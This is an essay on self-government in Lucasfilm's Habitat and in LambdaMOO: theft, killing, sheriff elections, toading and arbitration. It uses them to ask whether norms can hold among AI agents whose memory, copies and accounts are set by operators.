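# Self-government in Lucasfilm's Habitat and the making of norms among AI agents

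## What Habitat was, and what norms and AI agents are

Habitat was an online world that Lucasfilm Games built in the second half of the 1980s for owners of the Commodore 64, a cheap home computer. Each user steered a cartoon figure, called an avatar, through a shared town and the wilderness around it. Avatars could and did rob and shoot one another. In the popular account, the robbery and killing brought chaos, which led to rules and to certain avatars holding the authority to keep order. Atherton (2023), in *Chip Morningstar and Randy Farmer*, goes further and credits the users with self-government, under rules "independent of the server operators".

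Habitat's two designers were more reserved. *The Lessons of Lucasfilm's Habitat* (Morningstar and Farmer, 1990) lists the things people could do in their world, from falling in love to waging war, and ends with the chance to "experiment with self-government". People can experiment with self-government without establishing a government. This difference matters to anyone who takes Habitat as a precedent for AI agents, which are programs that may have to agree on shared rules of conduct when they work in groups.

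### The world and its owners

A user's Commodore 64 drew the picture and sent commands over the telephone, at about 30 characters a second, to a central host computer. The host kept the state of the whole world and enforced its physics. Morningstar and Farmer tried to design the host not to rely on anything a user's machine reported, because a clever user could tamper with the program at home, as some later did. Power over the world was therefore concentrated in the operator, the person or company that runs a world or an AI agent and can change its code, settings or accounts.

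At its largest, the test world had around 20,000 regions, each one screen wide and joined to as many as four others. A new avatar started with 2,000 tokens, the local money, and received 100 more each day its user logged in. Vending machines sold goods and pawn machines bought them back. Users could send private text, known as ESP, to anyone online, and could turn into a "ghost" to watch a region without taking part.

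Habitat also had guns, knives and clubs, and *Habitat Anecdotes* (Farmer, 1988) describes how killing worked. An avatar had 255 hit points and a successful shot removed perhaps 20, so an attacker needed about a dozen shots to kill a victim who stood still. The dead avatar reappeared at home with its head in its hand, its pockets empty and its hit points restored. Its house and bank balance were untouched, and its user still remembered being shot.

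That user was fairly easy to trace. Farmer had wanted avatars to be anonymous, but QuantumLink, the online service that carried Habitat, wanted a function for looking up the log-in name behind any avatar. Under their compromise, anyone who looked up another user's log-in name revealed their own to that person. Each log-in name belonged to a QuantumLink account, which usually came with a monthly bill.

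Habitat's test users paid eight cents a minute, or $4.80 an hour. One man who had spent about $35 on QuantumLink in two years ran up $270 in a month of Habitat and quit. About a quarter of the testers were QuantumLink staff with free accounts or free hours, and Farmer noticed that people who were not paying nearly always won the long treasure hunts. The designers planned for 20,000 avatars, but Farmer put the pilot group at about 400 people, and at the end of the same paper he said that his stories came from "only 200 or so". In a later essay, *Social Dimensions of Habitat's Citizenry*, he put the number of citizens at 500.

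Work on Habitat began in 1985. Lucasfilm showed it to selected press and industry people in Chicago in June 1986, according to Habitat Chronicles' *FACT CHECK* (2009), a list of corrections on the designers' blog. Farmer dated the shakedown period and paying test from that month until May 1988. Sources disagree about when the commercial version, Club Caribe, was released. Habitat Chronicles gives January 1988, while the Reno Project's *30 Year Anniversary of Club Caribe closing* (2024) gives about May 1989. The later date is more likely, since Farmer wrote in the autumn of 1988 that Habitat was still not a released product.

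QuantumLink sold Club Caribe as an island resort because, according to Morningstar in the blog's corrections, the company thought the original too weird to market. *Virtual worlds* (2026), a Works in Progress history with new interviews, reports that the weapons and magic wands from the test were missing at the launch, so the new world opened without the gunmen who had divided the old one. Club Caribe grew to some 15,000 users and closed on 20 February 1994. Fujitsu had started a Japanese version, Fujitsu Habitat, in 1990.

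Nearly all the first-hand evidence about the test comes from the two men who designed and ran it. Farmer operated it under the title of Oracle. In *Recovering a Lost Document*, Farmer (2026) republished the 1988 paper unaltered and remarked on how much of it "still holds", including the tension between operator power and community trust. His opinion is informed, but he is judging his own first paper.

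### Norms, conventions and locks

A norm is a shared standard of behaviour, such as queueing at a bakery, that members of a group follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of breaches. This definition is based on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out in detail. On that account, a person prefers to comply only if she believes that enough other people comply (an empirical expectation) and that enough of them expect her to comply and are perhaps ready to punish her if she does not (a normative expectation).

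Two flatmates who share a bathroom, for example, face a prisoner's dilemma if they have no norm about cleaning it. Each does best by leaving the cleaning to the other, so the bathroom stays dirty, although both would rather have shared the work. Bicchieri claims that a norm changes what each of them wants. A flatmate with the right expectations now likes it best when both clean, next best when neither does, less when she alone shirks, and least when she alone cleans. If those outcomes have the illustrative values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and *p* is the chance that the other flatmate cleans, then cleaning is worth 3*p* to her and shirking is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cleaning is better only if *p* is above one half.

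So a norm can collapse while everyone still approves of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community into which a large band of thieves moves. The residents stop expecting honesty, and then they find no reason to practise it. The outcome depends on *p*, which people mostly estimate from what they have seen others do and what they have heard about them.

A convention is a common way of doing something that each member of a group prefers to follow as long as the others do, even without the threat of punishment. Driving on the right is the standard example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains that David Lewis, whose 1969 book still frames the subject, treated conventions as arbitrary solutions to coordination problems. Suppose a telephone call drops. If both people redial, they get a busy signal, and if both wait, nothing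 happens. Each would rather the other paid for the new call, but would rather pay than not talk. In the Ohio town where Lewis grew up, the person who had placed the call redialled. This was a convention because the opposite practice would have worked equally well.

Fujitsu Habitat provides an example. In its first year, the system ran only from one in the afternoon until eleven at night, and users paid for their time online. Regulars began logging in within a minute of nine in the evening because they knew the other regulars would be there. No one punished latecomers. The closing time had shaped this habit, but Farmer reported that the nine o'clock peak remained after two years of round-the-clock service.

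The distinction between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because once everybody expects and prefers conformity, anyone who doesn't conform will meet with reproach or distrust. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, and that a group could keep a convention for ever without anyone thinking it obligatory. Gilbert's point is the more useful one here, because evidence that a group has settled on a common habit is not by itself evidence that it has a norm.

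A written rule is a standard that somebody has put into words and issued to the people it is meant to bind, such as a library's limit on loans. It may lack a norm behind it, as when borrowers routinely return books late. Habitat's first church had written rules. Its founder, a Greek Orthodox minister outside the game, forbade his followers to carry weapons, steal or take part in violence.

A sanction is a cost that others impose on a member for breaking a norm or rule, as when a neighbour stops lending tools to a man who never returns them. In Habitat, a few people could punish an avatar who went about shooting others by together sending him very short ESP messages, which made his screen scroll faster than he could read. Farmer wrote that "we developed" this form of harassment, so it is unclear how far it was the users' own idea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sanctions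 generally work well in small groups whose members deal with one another repeatedly, know who is who and can easily see what the others are doing. The users in Habitat's test were close to being such a group.

People often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and almost certain to get away with breaking it, so sanctions are not the only reason they comply. Bicchieri's explanation is that someone who has learned to cooperate in a close-knit group, perhaps with some sacrifice, cooperates by default in new encounters and stops only when the sacrifice becomes too great. This default, like the fear of punishment, depends on the person retaining past experience.

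The purpose of a sanction is deterrence, which discourages an act by punishing it after somebody has done it, as a speeding fine does. Prevention can replace sanctions by changing the system so that the act becomes impossible, as bollards do for cars in a pedestrian street. Whenever the church's minister put out flowers, someone stole and pawned them while he was offline, until Farmer put a lock on the front door. The lock worked whether or not anyone in town thought stealing flowers was wrong. It would also have stopped a thief with no memory, whom a fine could not deter.

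Users argued at length over which of these remedies they wanted and elected a sheriff during the debate, but only the operator could add this kind of lock.

### What an AI agent consists of

In his essay on Habitat's citizens, Farmer had already described software robots and agents that act in a user's name while the user is away, and asked who is responsible when one of them steals or damages property. He also described "autocollusion", in which a user creates extra personae to collect their resources and give them to the main one. Users had an obvious reason to try it, because Habitat gave every newcomer 2,000 tokens. In both cases, though, a single person was behind the agent or the personae, and that person had a memory and could be embarrassed. This was true even of users who identified little with their avatars. When Farmer questioned fifty Fujitsu Habitat users in December 1990, only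 26% both regarded the avatar as themselves and behaved in the world as they usually did.

An AI agent has no such person inside it. It starts from a model, a trained AI system whose abilities and general habits are stored in a very large set of numbers called weights. An operator can start any number of agents from one model. Each is a single running instance with its own instructions (text describing its job and what it may do), tools and memory. The memory includes a running record of the messages and results from the current job and, for some agents, files where the agent stores notes for later use. An agent usually acts through an account, with a name and permissions that other people and programs can recognise.

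A copy is another agent started from the same model, and sometimes from the same instructions and memory. A reset ends or restarts an agent so that it loses what it learned while running.

| Part | In a copy | After a reset |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Identical | Unchanged |
| Instructions | The same, if the operator supplies them again | The same, unless the operator edits them |
| Running record | Usually empty; the operator can duplicate it | Gone |
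| Memory files | Shared, duplicated or absent, as the operator chooses | Gone in a full reset; a partial one can spare them |
| Account | One for all copies, or one each | Usually the same |

Suppose an AI agent handles refunds for a shop. In its first week the warehouse staff complain that it approves refunds without asking for a photograph of the damage, so it writes a note in its memory file to ask for one in future. On a busy Monday the operator starts nineteen copies of the agent. If the copies receive the memory file, all twenty agents ask for photographs, although the staff complained to only one of them. If the copies receive only the original instructions, they don't ask. If all twenty also work through one account, the staff see what looks like a single colleague who keeps the agreement on some days and breaks it on others, and they can't tell which agent to blame.

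Suppose instead that there are no copies, and the operator restarts the first agent after a software update and clears its files. The agent keeps its name and log-in but has no record of the complaint, which the staff remember and reasonably expect to have had an effect. In Habitat, by contrast, an avatar that was killed lost its place and belongings, but its user remembered what had happened.

Notes can make up for some of the loss. *Convention for One* (2026), a philosophical paper about people rather than machines, argues that a person can have conventions with her own future self. Its first example is Kate, who takes a pill if she wakes at night but cannot remember in the morning whether she took it. She starts tipping the bottle over after taking the pill, as a signal to her later self, though the opposite code would have worked just as well. A memory file could serve a restarted agent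 similarly. But Kate forgets only whether she took the pill, and she still remembers what a tipped bottle means. After a full reset, an agent has to find the meaning of its notes in its weights or its instructions, if the notes survive. The paper also grants that its examples involve little or no obligation, so Kate's convention is much weaker than a norm that other people hold her to.

In Habitat, the same person saw how others behaved, felt their disapproval, kept the name they knew and would be back the next evening. All of these helped support norms. An AI agent's operator can keep or remove each one separately. Which of them does a norm need, and which does an AI agent have?

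## What Habitat's users and operators did about theft and killing

Killing was by far the most contentious issue in Habitat's test. It was linked to theft because a killed avatar lost everything it was carrying, as well as its place on the map. The user kept the same account and name, and remembered who had fired. The claim that Habitat's users made their own law rests on how they and the operators responded to killing and theft.

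### What a thief or a killer could take

Users directed their avatars with a joystick and four commands. *A New Force in Games, Part 2* (2015), a history of Lucasfilm's games group, lists the commands as go, do, get and put. "Get" picked up whatever the user pointed at, and early in the test that included an object in another avatar's hand, so a thief could snatch it and run. Objects in pockets were safe, but an avatar could normally carry only one thing at a time unless it had a bag or a box, so users often put things down. Farmer noted that an object on the ground had no owner.

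A region held at most six avatars, so a theft could have at most four visible witnesses besides the thief and the victim, although ghosts might be watching too.

Users could also rob an avatar by killing it, though this took longer than ordinary theft. Farmer described a typical victim as a beginner who hears a bang, sees his avatar knocked to the ground and types to ask why he is sitting down, while the bandit fires another dozen shots. The beginner was probably also carrying all his money. Experienced users kept moving or turned into ghosts, which weapons could not harm.

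Reno Project's *Habitat Mayhem* is a transcript of message-board posts that testers wrote between 30 August and 21 September 1987. In it, one victim, a user called Caterwaul, reports that he died carrying everything he owned, along with paints, a compass and a flashlight that apparently belonged to somebody else. He apologised to the owner on the board and promised that these would be the first things he bought, although the software did not oblige him to replace them. He also asked whether anyone could spare three tokens for a drink.

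Nine days after Caterwaul's post, the killer, a user called Celebrindl, wrote that he had only just learned how big an issue the death had become. He said the two of them had been testing whether a ban on weapons worked in that area, with Caterwaul stabbing while he shot. Neither, he said, had thought to check Caterwaul's health until Caterwaul vanished from the screen. The debt and the damaged reputation outlasted the avatar's death because the same people were still there under the same names. An AI agent would not have known about either after a full reset.

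### The argument on the message board

The transcript opens with a quarrel over a gun. A user called Cornelius lost his connection just after putting it down, and Celebrindl picked it up and sold it. Celebrindl then received angry messages, including a warning that he didn't know who he was dealing with and should check Cornelius's ID. Cornelius was on QuantumLink's in-house staff. Celebrindl asked the board whether he deserved to be harassed or have his account cancelled for this. As he understood it, theft was part of the game, and Habitat even published a list of its most active thieves.

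The testers agreed on little in their replies. Several said it was only a game. Another said there was enough stealing in real life and asked why anyone would bring it online. A user called Aggie said she would keep or pawn an abandoned object if she didn't know whose it was, but if she had seen somebody drop it she would look after it for them. Someone else had taken a telephone from a room after asking the only other avatar there whether it was theirs. Many of these people had their own standards, and some kept to them carefully, but they lacked the shared expectation that makes a norm. Nobody on the board could count on most others to leave things alone, or to disapprove of those who didn't.

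Some testers looked to the operators to learn what Habitat allowed. An editorial in the draft first issue of *Habitat Weekly Rant*, the in-world newspaper, had described the paper as the official source for the Oracle's pronouncements and for important changes to the world. One tester argued that Habitat must disapprove of theft because the paper had given so much attention to the prosecution of four amulet thieves. The operators very likely staged that trial as entertainment, since Farmer's first treasure hunt, a search for a lost amulet, opened with a trial performed as a play. Another tester remembered reading that wrongdoers risked having their heads turned into goats' heads.

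The testers had plenty of ideas about remedies, and some needed no help from the operators:

- One user suggested passing round the names of habitual thieves and not inviting them to hot-tub parties.
- Another travelled with a friend, who stood guard while he showed off his possessions.
- A third bought a knife and announced that she would use it.
- Caterwaul wanted to revive a group called the Lords of the Abyss as a volunteer police force, whose thieves would rob only avatars that others had complained about and whose warriors would kill only killers.

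Other ideas could be carried out only by whoever controlled the software. On 2 September, a user called Aelora asked for a change that would stop avatars from taking things out of each other's hands. A priest who posted as Greg P wanted killers to lose their fortunes and homes, and perhaps to be held as ghosts for a time. Celebrindl objected that Habitat was a business, and that customers who paid by the minute would not pay to be ghosts.

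People disagreed about the purpose of the list of thieves in the Hall of Records. Greg P thought it rewarded stealing, and he formally protested against it and the matching list of killers. Celebrindl and Aggie thought the lists were meant as warnings. The list of thieves was not very accurate, because the theft counter went up whenever an avatar took something from another's hands, even if it was taking back its own property. Celebrindl had a score of seven. He said his only real theft was of Cornelius's gun, and that the counter had missed it because the gun was on the ground.

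A tester called Chameleon wrote that some "juvenile delinquents" whom QuantumLink had thrown off the service were back under other names. Dropping a name with a bad reputation and returning under a new one is called whitewashing. It defeats both a warning list and a boycott of hot-tub parties.

### The safe town and the vote on killing

The operators responded mainly by changing the system so that users could steal from each other's hands or shoot each other only outside the city limits. Later online worlds used various forms of this arrangement.

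One user had been shooting people at random (to make a point, according to Morningstar and Farmer), and the argument became so heated that the operators held a vote among the users. Half said killing was a crime, and the other half said it was part of the fun.

Farmer thought the outlaw had shown that combat was fun for "over half the audience", although the vote he had just reported was a tie. He also saw no reason to ban weapons, since anyone who didn't want to fight could turn into a ghost and leave. A tester called Del March had already mocked that argument on the message board by imagining QuantumLink telling a paying customer who had been robbed, "Yes, but you could have ghosted to avoid it."

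The operators' two papers disagree about the order of these events and about several other things.

| Point | Farmer, 1988 | Morningstar and Farmer, 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe town | An early fix, told before the vote | A compromise after the vote |
| Sheriff | The operators decided to hold elections | "Somebody" suggested having one |
| Ransom of DEATH's gun | The two sides met in town | A neutral avatar stood between them |
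| Mispriced vending machines | During the alpha test | During the pilot test |

The order of the vote and the code change matters most. In the 1990 version, the users split evenly and the operators then gave each side half the map, which looks much like politics. In the 1988 version, the operators had already made killing impossible in town, which they regarded as the easy decision, and the users then voted on killing in the places where it was still possible.

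The message board supports the 1988 version, at least for guns. By 5 September 1987 a tester had noticed that many places, perhaps most, seemed free of weapons, and had heard that guns still worked in the woods. No post in the transcript mentions a vote. Farmer also placed the random shootings "outside of town", which makes the most sense if guns no longer worked in town.

Snatching seems to have lasted longer. On 17 September Celebrindl was still describing it as something avatars did, and on 20 September a user called Becky proposed making the town free of theft and killing, while remarking that most such zones were active anyway. The operators probably banned theft and killing in the town in stages, starting with guns. If so, Aelora asked for the ban on snatching before they had finished, and users had more influence on the change than Farmer credits them with in his paper. As far as anyone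 recorded, though, they had no vote on it.

### A sheriff without powers

After the change, users still complained that thieves could take whatever people put down, even in town, and that gunmen operated in the wilderness. Morningstar and Farmer recalled that many users wanted somebody to prevent or punish these crimes but had no idea how to go about it, because they had always lived in a world where others provided law and justice. That seems unfair to the testers of September 1987, who had come up with a boycott, confiscation, wanted posters and a police force within three weeks.

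It's not clear who first proposed a sheriff. Farmer wrote that "we decided to hold sheriff elections". The later paper attributes the idea to "somebody", which sounds like a user. This is plausible, because one tester who watched a robbery had complained on the board that there were no police to appeal to. But many of the testers worked for QuantumLink or helped to run its services, so even a user who suggested it might have been the operators' colleague. Either way, the operators devised the voting mechanism and found the volunteers to hold the election.

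Three avatars stood for sheriff, making statements and taking questions before a large crowd in the meeting hall of Populopolis, Habitat's main town. Farmer attended as a ghost. He typed remarks in advance ("Vote for Foon!"), appeared just long enough to send them and vanished before anyone could find out who he was. The favourite was a friendly man who, unknown to many voters, had led a group that made a fortune from badly priced vending machines. Farmer knew this, presumably from his own investigation as operator, and during one of his brief appearances he asked why anyone should vote for a sheriff who had raised his campaign money in such an unusual way. Mud-slinging followed, but the favourite still won by a landslide.

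The operators had a directive not to interfere in Habitat's politics or set up a government. Farmer nonetheless took part anonymously in its election campaign. He told the story as a piece of fun, and it probably was, but he had complete power over the world in which the election was held.

For weeks afterwards the sheriff was a respected figurehead with some moral authority, but the operators could not decide what powers to give him. They considered a right to shoot anyone anywhere, a more powerful gun, and a wand that would send people to jail. They also wondered about courts, laws and lawyers. Late in the test, Farmer thought to ask the users. A "Committee for a Safer Habitat" sent everyone a mailing about what the sheriff should be able to do, and users then voted a second time, on what counted as a crime and which powers he should have.

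The test closed before the operators could act on the answers. Both papers report that the users were divided between anarchy and government, but neither gives the figures.

Habitat's users judged at least one dispute by vote, in a room that only the operators could have built. In September 2024 Reno Project's *Lucasfilm's Habitat Text and World Restoration news* reported that volunteers had recovered 13 full issues of Habitat's newspaper from videotapes that a user made in 1988. The issues helped them locate an Avatar's Court on a street that had opened that February. The court had a jury room, where avatars voted by pressing one of three buttons on the wall, and the issue of 2 March described a case that used it. Neither of the designers' papers mentions the case.

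### What users made for themselves

Users did better with smaller matters. One of the operators' wands made its victim jump and shout "Hah!" When users tired of the joke, they turned it into a duel with two combatants, two wands and a judge. The judge gave the signal, and the first to hit the other three times won. Farmer credits this game entirely to the users. Going by his description, people rather than the software counted the hits, so a duel worked only if the players accepted the judge's word. Players who wanted another match had an obvious reason to accept it.

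The sleep-over was also the users' own invention. Habitat restricted entry to a home while its owner was away, but a user who logged out inside somebody else's home could log in there later, with the host absent and all the host's belongings within reach. An invitation to sleep over was therefore a minor honour, because the host gave up the software's protection and relied on the guest instead. This made sense only if the host knew the guest and expected to meet him again, and if the guest would mind losing the friendship.

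The Order of the Holy Walnut, the church whose flowers kept disappearing, became quite popular, and Morningstar and Farmer described its founder as very highly respected. He may have been Greg P from the message board, who was also a priest. The church's rules applied only to people who had chosen to join, so they did not constrain the thieves.

The message flooding that made a screen unreadable was aimed at the man who shot people at random. It is the only active punishment for killing that either paper describes. He had no trial, and about half the voters in the poll didn't think he had committed a crime. The operators may have been involved, so it isn't a clear example of users enforcing a norm on one another, and Farmer didn't record whether it worked. But it did reach the person responsible, because the senders could find his name, and he would remember it the next time he was tempted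 to shoot someone.

### The two stolen guns

Late in the test, an active user who had recently joined QuantumLink's staff designed the Dungeon of Death. Two operators played its masters, DEATH and THE SHADOW, whose guns killed in one shot instead of the usual twelve. Visitors knew the risk and emptied their pockets before going in, so they lost very little if they died there.

One night a user killed DEATH, an avatar played by a staff member. DEATH dropped his gun, as any other avatar would, and the user took it. The staff member ordered him to give it back. The user refused because he thought he had won it fairly, and he returned it only after the operator threatened to cancel his account. He and many of his friends were upset.

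The next night Farmer played DEATH. The previous operator had forgotten to heal the character, who died after two hits, and another user took the gun. This time Farmer stayed in character and threatened to come and kill her. She said she would stay in town, where he couldn't hurt her. After about an hour they agreed that DEATH would buy the gun back for 10,000 tokens.

The exchange took place in the centre of town. According to Morningstar and Farmer, a neutral avatar acted as go-between so neither side could cheat, and a crowd came to watch. The newspaper covered it the next morning. A go-between helps because both sides trust him more than each other, and he would lose that trust by running off with the gun or the money. Farmer's earlier paper doesn't mention him, and neither paper records whose idea it was to use one.

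The designers told the two stories together to make a point about good management, and they were right that the second solution left everyone happier. But the woman could bargain only because the operators had made the town safe and Farmer chose to follow that rule himself. He could have removed the gun with a few keystrokes. The ransom probably cost him nothing, because an operator could create a bank account as easily as delete one.

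### Wands, dolls and crystal balls

Operators settled other problems, including thefts with magic wands, without bargaining. A vending machine in the dungeon sold the wands for 1,000 tokens each. A wand never wore out, and it sent any avatar the user pointed it at to the Oracle in the middle of town. Soon nearly everyone had one. Thieves travelled as ghosts, waited until somebody put down their belongings, reappeared, sent the owner to the Oracle and took the goods.

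Farmer had always meant to limit the number of charges in a wand but had been too busy fixing bugs, and now he did it. Many users were outraged, partly because some of them had been using wands to rescue lost people. The limit affected rescuers as much as thieves. A sheriff who could punish theft might have distinguished between them, though he would have had to catch the thief first. Nobody in Habitat had the chance to compare the two approaches, but researchers have since done so in simulated towns.

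The vending-machine affair began with a pricing mistake. Habitat's designers had varied prices between machines to make the economy more interesting, but two machines sold items for less than a pawn machine would pay for them. Dolls cost 75 tokens and pawned for 100, and crystal balls cost 18,000 and pawned for 30,000. A newcomer with 2,000 tokens and enough boxes to carry the dolls could have made enough to buy a crystal ball in eight trips. A few users shuttled between the machines for hours. By morning Habitat's money supply had grown fivefold, and at least three avatars had hundreds of thousands of tokens each.

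Farmer was furious. He thought they had cheated, and had made it worse by not reporting the bug. When he wrote to the two richest, they replied that they had got the money "fair and square" and wouldn't tell him how. They told him after much pleading, and the operators corrected the prices. Neither paper mentions any attempt to take the money back. The newly rich users spent much of it on treasure hunts for others, and their ringleader became sheriff.

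Farmer and the users disagreed about a norm, and the users seem to have won. Farmer saw the prices as a software error that a decent person would have reported, while the traders saw them as ordinary prices. He came to think that his double role was part of the trouble, because users didn't know that the avatar asking about their money belonged to the lead programmer. Voters later heard his accusation, without knowing who had made it, and elected the man he had accused by a wide margin.

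### The level users could not touch

Morningstar and Farmer explained the limits of users' control by dividing a virtual world into two levels. The percipient level is what users see and experience, including conversation, trade, churches and elections. The infrastructure level is the software underneath, which sets the world's physics, such as whether a gun fires in town or a door opens. They advised giving users control of the percipient level but trusting nobody with the infrastructure, because someone who could alter the software might cheat without the others knowing, spoil the illusion, or crash the whole system.

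The sheriff's authority depended on decisions at these different levels. Users chose him and decided how much to respect him, but a jail, a special gun or a right to shoot in town would have required new code, which only the operators could write. A referendum on his powers was therefore only a request to the operators, however many people voted, and it lapsed when the test ended.

The designers thought operators should also stay at the percipient level where possible, and gave the ransom as an example of how to do it. Users had no way to hold operators to this. In a 2022 post about trading in online games, Farmer wrote that the operator ultimately has complete control over a game's economy and can reverse practically any transaction.

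Both men have also said things that sound like the opposite. Dynamist Blog's *Learning from Habitat* quotes Morningstar as saying that he and his coworkers were God but could not "predict or dictate the outcome" of what they set up. Farmer told the games journalist Cody Bye that the people were in control and that anyone who builds a virtual world enters a partnership with the customers. These remarks are about what users do with a world. An operator can decide that guns won't fire in town without knowing who will win an election there.

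Much of the popular account of rules and avatars in authority is wrong. The most effective rule was a change to the software, which the operators probably began before the vote on killing. That vote produced no majority. The one avatar with a title had no powers, and the users' decision about what powers he should have never took effect. Atherton's claim that the rules were independent of the server operators is the weakest part of that account, since the operators ran the polls, built the courthouse and changed the world's physics when they saw fit.

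Still, users argued seriously about what kind of society they wanted, elected an officer after a contested campaign, and invented customs that worked without supporting code. Morningstar and Farmer claimed only that users were experimenting with self-government, and that is a fair description.

### How good the evidence is

Farmer's 1988 notes were raw material for the 1990 joint paper, so an anecdote that appears in both is not independently confirmed. Where the two conflict, the 1988 version is generally more likely to be right, because Farmer recorded it soon after the test, whereas he and a colleague shaped the later version for a conference two years afterward. The testers' posts also support the 1988 version on when the code change came in the sequence of events.

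Those posts and the recovered newspapers are valuable because people wrote them at the time, but both have problems as evidence. The testers of September 1987 played for free, and Del March remarked that all of them supported QuantumLink in one way or another. They had a professional reason to get along, and a few could look up a rival's status at the company. They also knew they were testing software. When one tester shot another to see whether the gun worked, or took something and put it back, it wasn't quite a crime even to those who thought Habitat had crimes. The newspaper's editor had a free account, and Farmer published the issues for much of the test.

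Farmer warned that his sample was very small and leaned towards Actives (the regulars) and Motivators (the people who started things). He estimated that at least half of all users were passive and came mainly to read their mail and the newspaper and collect their daily tokens. Neither paper gives the number of people who voted on killing. If the passive users did not vote, the even split describes only the opinions of the more active ones.

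Nobody counted thefts or killings before and after the town became safe, and the Hall of Records counted something else. There was also no second Habitat for comparison, either without the safe town or with a sheriff who could jail people. This one case shows that users can keep up customs like the duel and the sleep-over with no penalty in the software, but not how often such customs appear or how long they would last among thousands of strangers.

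Another difficulty in applying Habitat to AI agents is that its users always had memory, an account and a known name together. If Caterwaul did replace the lost paints, we cannot tell whether he did so because he remembered the debt, because the owner could find him, or because he would have been ashamed not to.

Morningstar and Farmer ended their account of the sheriff by saying they thought a virtual world can start without a government and evolve one as needed. Farmer later told Bye that the lessons of Habitat had held up very well where he and Morningstar were reporting what they had seen, and less well where they "prognosticated a little bit". They had seen the duels, but their claim about government was a forecast, because the pilot closed before Habitat's sheriff could arrest anybody.

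## How other online worlds made and lost their own laws

Habitat's test was too short to show whether laws made by users could last, but some other online worlds ran long enough. The best documented is LambdaMOO, a text-only world that Pavel Curtis, a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory, opened to the public in February 1991. Users typed commands to walk around a sprawling mansion and met as characters whose descriptions they had written. By 1996 it had about 6,000 registered characters and a long waiting list.

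LambdaMOO's users also had far more control over the software than Habitat's. According to 50 Years of Text Games' *LambdaMOO*, they could write programs from inside the world, build rooms and objects that had their own commands, and let others extend what they had made. One helicopter had more than twenty commands. But only the administrators, known as wizards, could delete a character, and only Curtis could appoint a wizard.

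### The wizards step back

At first the wizards both fixed bugs and settled quarrels. Jennifer Mnookin, whose study of LambdaMOO's law appears in Ludlow's *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias* (2001), calls them benevolent dictators. They grew tired of settling quarrels as more than 800 people a week connected from almost 30 countries. In a memo titled "LambdaMOO Takes a New Direction", Curtis announced that the wizards were leaving the "discipline/manners/arbitration business" and would act only as technicians. He admitted he could still shut the world down at any moment, but said only a fool would do it.

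The memo more likely dates from December 1992 than from early 1993, the date Mnookin gives. In *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993), the journalist Julian Dibbell places it four months before an incident in March 1993 that showed how little the players had set up to replace the wizards.

### Mr. Bungle

On a Monday night at the end of that month, a character called Mr. Bungle used a program called a voodoo doll in LambdaMOO's crowded living room. The doll printed sentences that made other characters appear to do things their users had never typed, and Mr. Bungle used it to describe them taking part in violent sexual acts. Other players threw him out of the room, but the doll still worked from a distance, and he continued until an experienced player shut him in a cage.

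One of the victims, a character called legba, asked for Mr. Bungle to be "toaded", which in LambdaMOO meant deleting the character and its account. Within a day, about 50 players had backed the request and a dozen or so had opposed it. Such widespread public disapproval supports a norm, but the players had no adequate sanction. Anyone could use the @gag command to stop seeing what another character typed, but that would have hidden the assault from its victims while everyone else in the room kept reading it. Only a wizard could toad anyone, and the wizards had promised to stop making such decisions.

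Around 30 people met on the third evening to decide what to do. Some wanted written rules and elected officials before anyone was punished, and others wanted the wizards back in charge. Several anarchists, including legba, argued that a community could properly banish someone by consensus. Mr. Bungle turned up and said he had been conducting a sort of psychological experiment, with no consequences for his real life. After almost three hours the meeting petered out. A wizard called JoeFeedback, who had said little all evening, then deleted Mr. Bungle on his own authority.

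A few days later a character called Dr. Jest appeared, who had a habit of stuffing other players into a jar that contained a miniature Mr. Bungle. His user had needed only a new Internet account to get round the ban, because LambdaMOO's registration program treated him as a newcomer. Fifty-two people signed a petition to have him toaded too, but it had not reached a vote when Dibbell wrote his article.

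Dibbell nevertheless thought the punishment had some effect. Dr. Jest was less aggressive than Mr. Bungle, and eventually he stopped logging in. Dibbell never managed to interview him, so the reason is a guess. If the toading did restrain him, it was because his user remembered it, since the new account had nothing on its record. An AI agent that lost its memory and came back under a new account would have neither the memory nor the record of its punishment.

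Dibbell also noticed that newcomers, as anonymous guests, often saw LambdaMOO as a playpen where they could act out anything without blame. They began to care about their reputations only after spending time there with a fixed character.

### Petitions, ballots and volunteer judges

Curtis had been away on business during the affair. When he returned, he read through the arguments and announced a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. (Mnookin treats this as part of the original New Direction, but Dibbell's more detailed sequence is probably right.)

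Any character at least 30 days old could start a petition. Once ten players had signed it, a wizard checked whether it was, among other things, precise enough to program and compatible with real-world law. Wizards weren't supposed to reject a petition merely because they disliked it. An approved petition then needed further signatures, equal to 5 per cent of the average turnout, to become a ballot, and the ballot needed twice as many votes for as against to pass.

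By February 1996 the players had passed 44 ballots. One gave experienced players a command to eject a badly behaved guest for an hour. Another let players keep people they disliked out of their rooms. These measures changed the code, so they worked even if players disagreed about what they meant.

Standards of conduct caused more trouble. One ballot would have made toading the recommended punishment for virtual rape. Players voted for it by 541 to 379, short of the two-thirds it needed to pass. Another ballot added a paragraph to the help file on manners, warning that the community did not tolerate sexual harassment and might expel offenders. In each new harassment case, players argued about whether the paragraph was law or advice, and no one had the authority to decide.

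Players also voted to set up arbitration. Volunteers who had belonged to LambdaMOO for at least four months heard disputes between two characters and could order almost any penalty within the world, including toading. Other arbitrators could overturn a decision. Arbitrators could not make general rules, and their decisions set no precedent.

In one LambdaMOO dispute, a player wanted an object numbered 93939. The system issued object numbers in sequence, so he used up hundreds of them by creating objects and immediately destroying them. His opponents argued that the numbers belonged to everyone. He temporarily lost some of his programming powers.

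In another case, lucifuge2 kept moving other characters against their will to places such as "the cinder pile". Arbitrators had already punished the same user several times under other names. This time the arbitrator first proposed publishing information about where the user connected from, which would have extended the penalty from the character to the person. After a public argument, the arbitrator settled for two months of "time out", during which lucifuge2 could use only basic communication commands. This required a new class of character. Most of the arbitrators' penalties took effect only if a wizard carried them out.

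### The wizards return

Players disagreed about whether LambdaMOO needed more law or less. One faction proposed a supreme court, which won a majority but not the two-thirds it needed. The other proposed letting people settle disputes with toy bats, and anyone hit often enough would be banished for 24 hours. That lost by 345 votes to 376. Hardly anybody liked the arbitration system, but neither faction had the votes to replace it.

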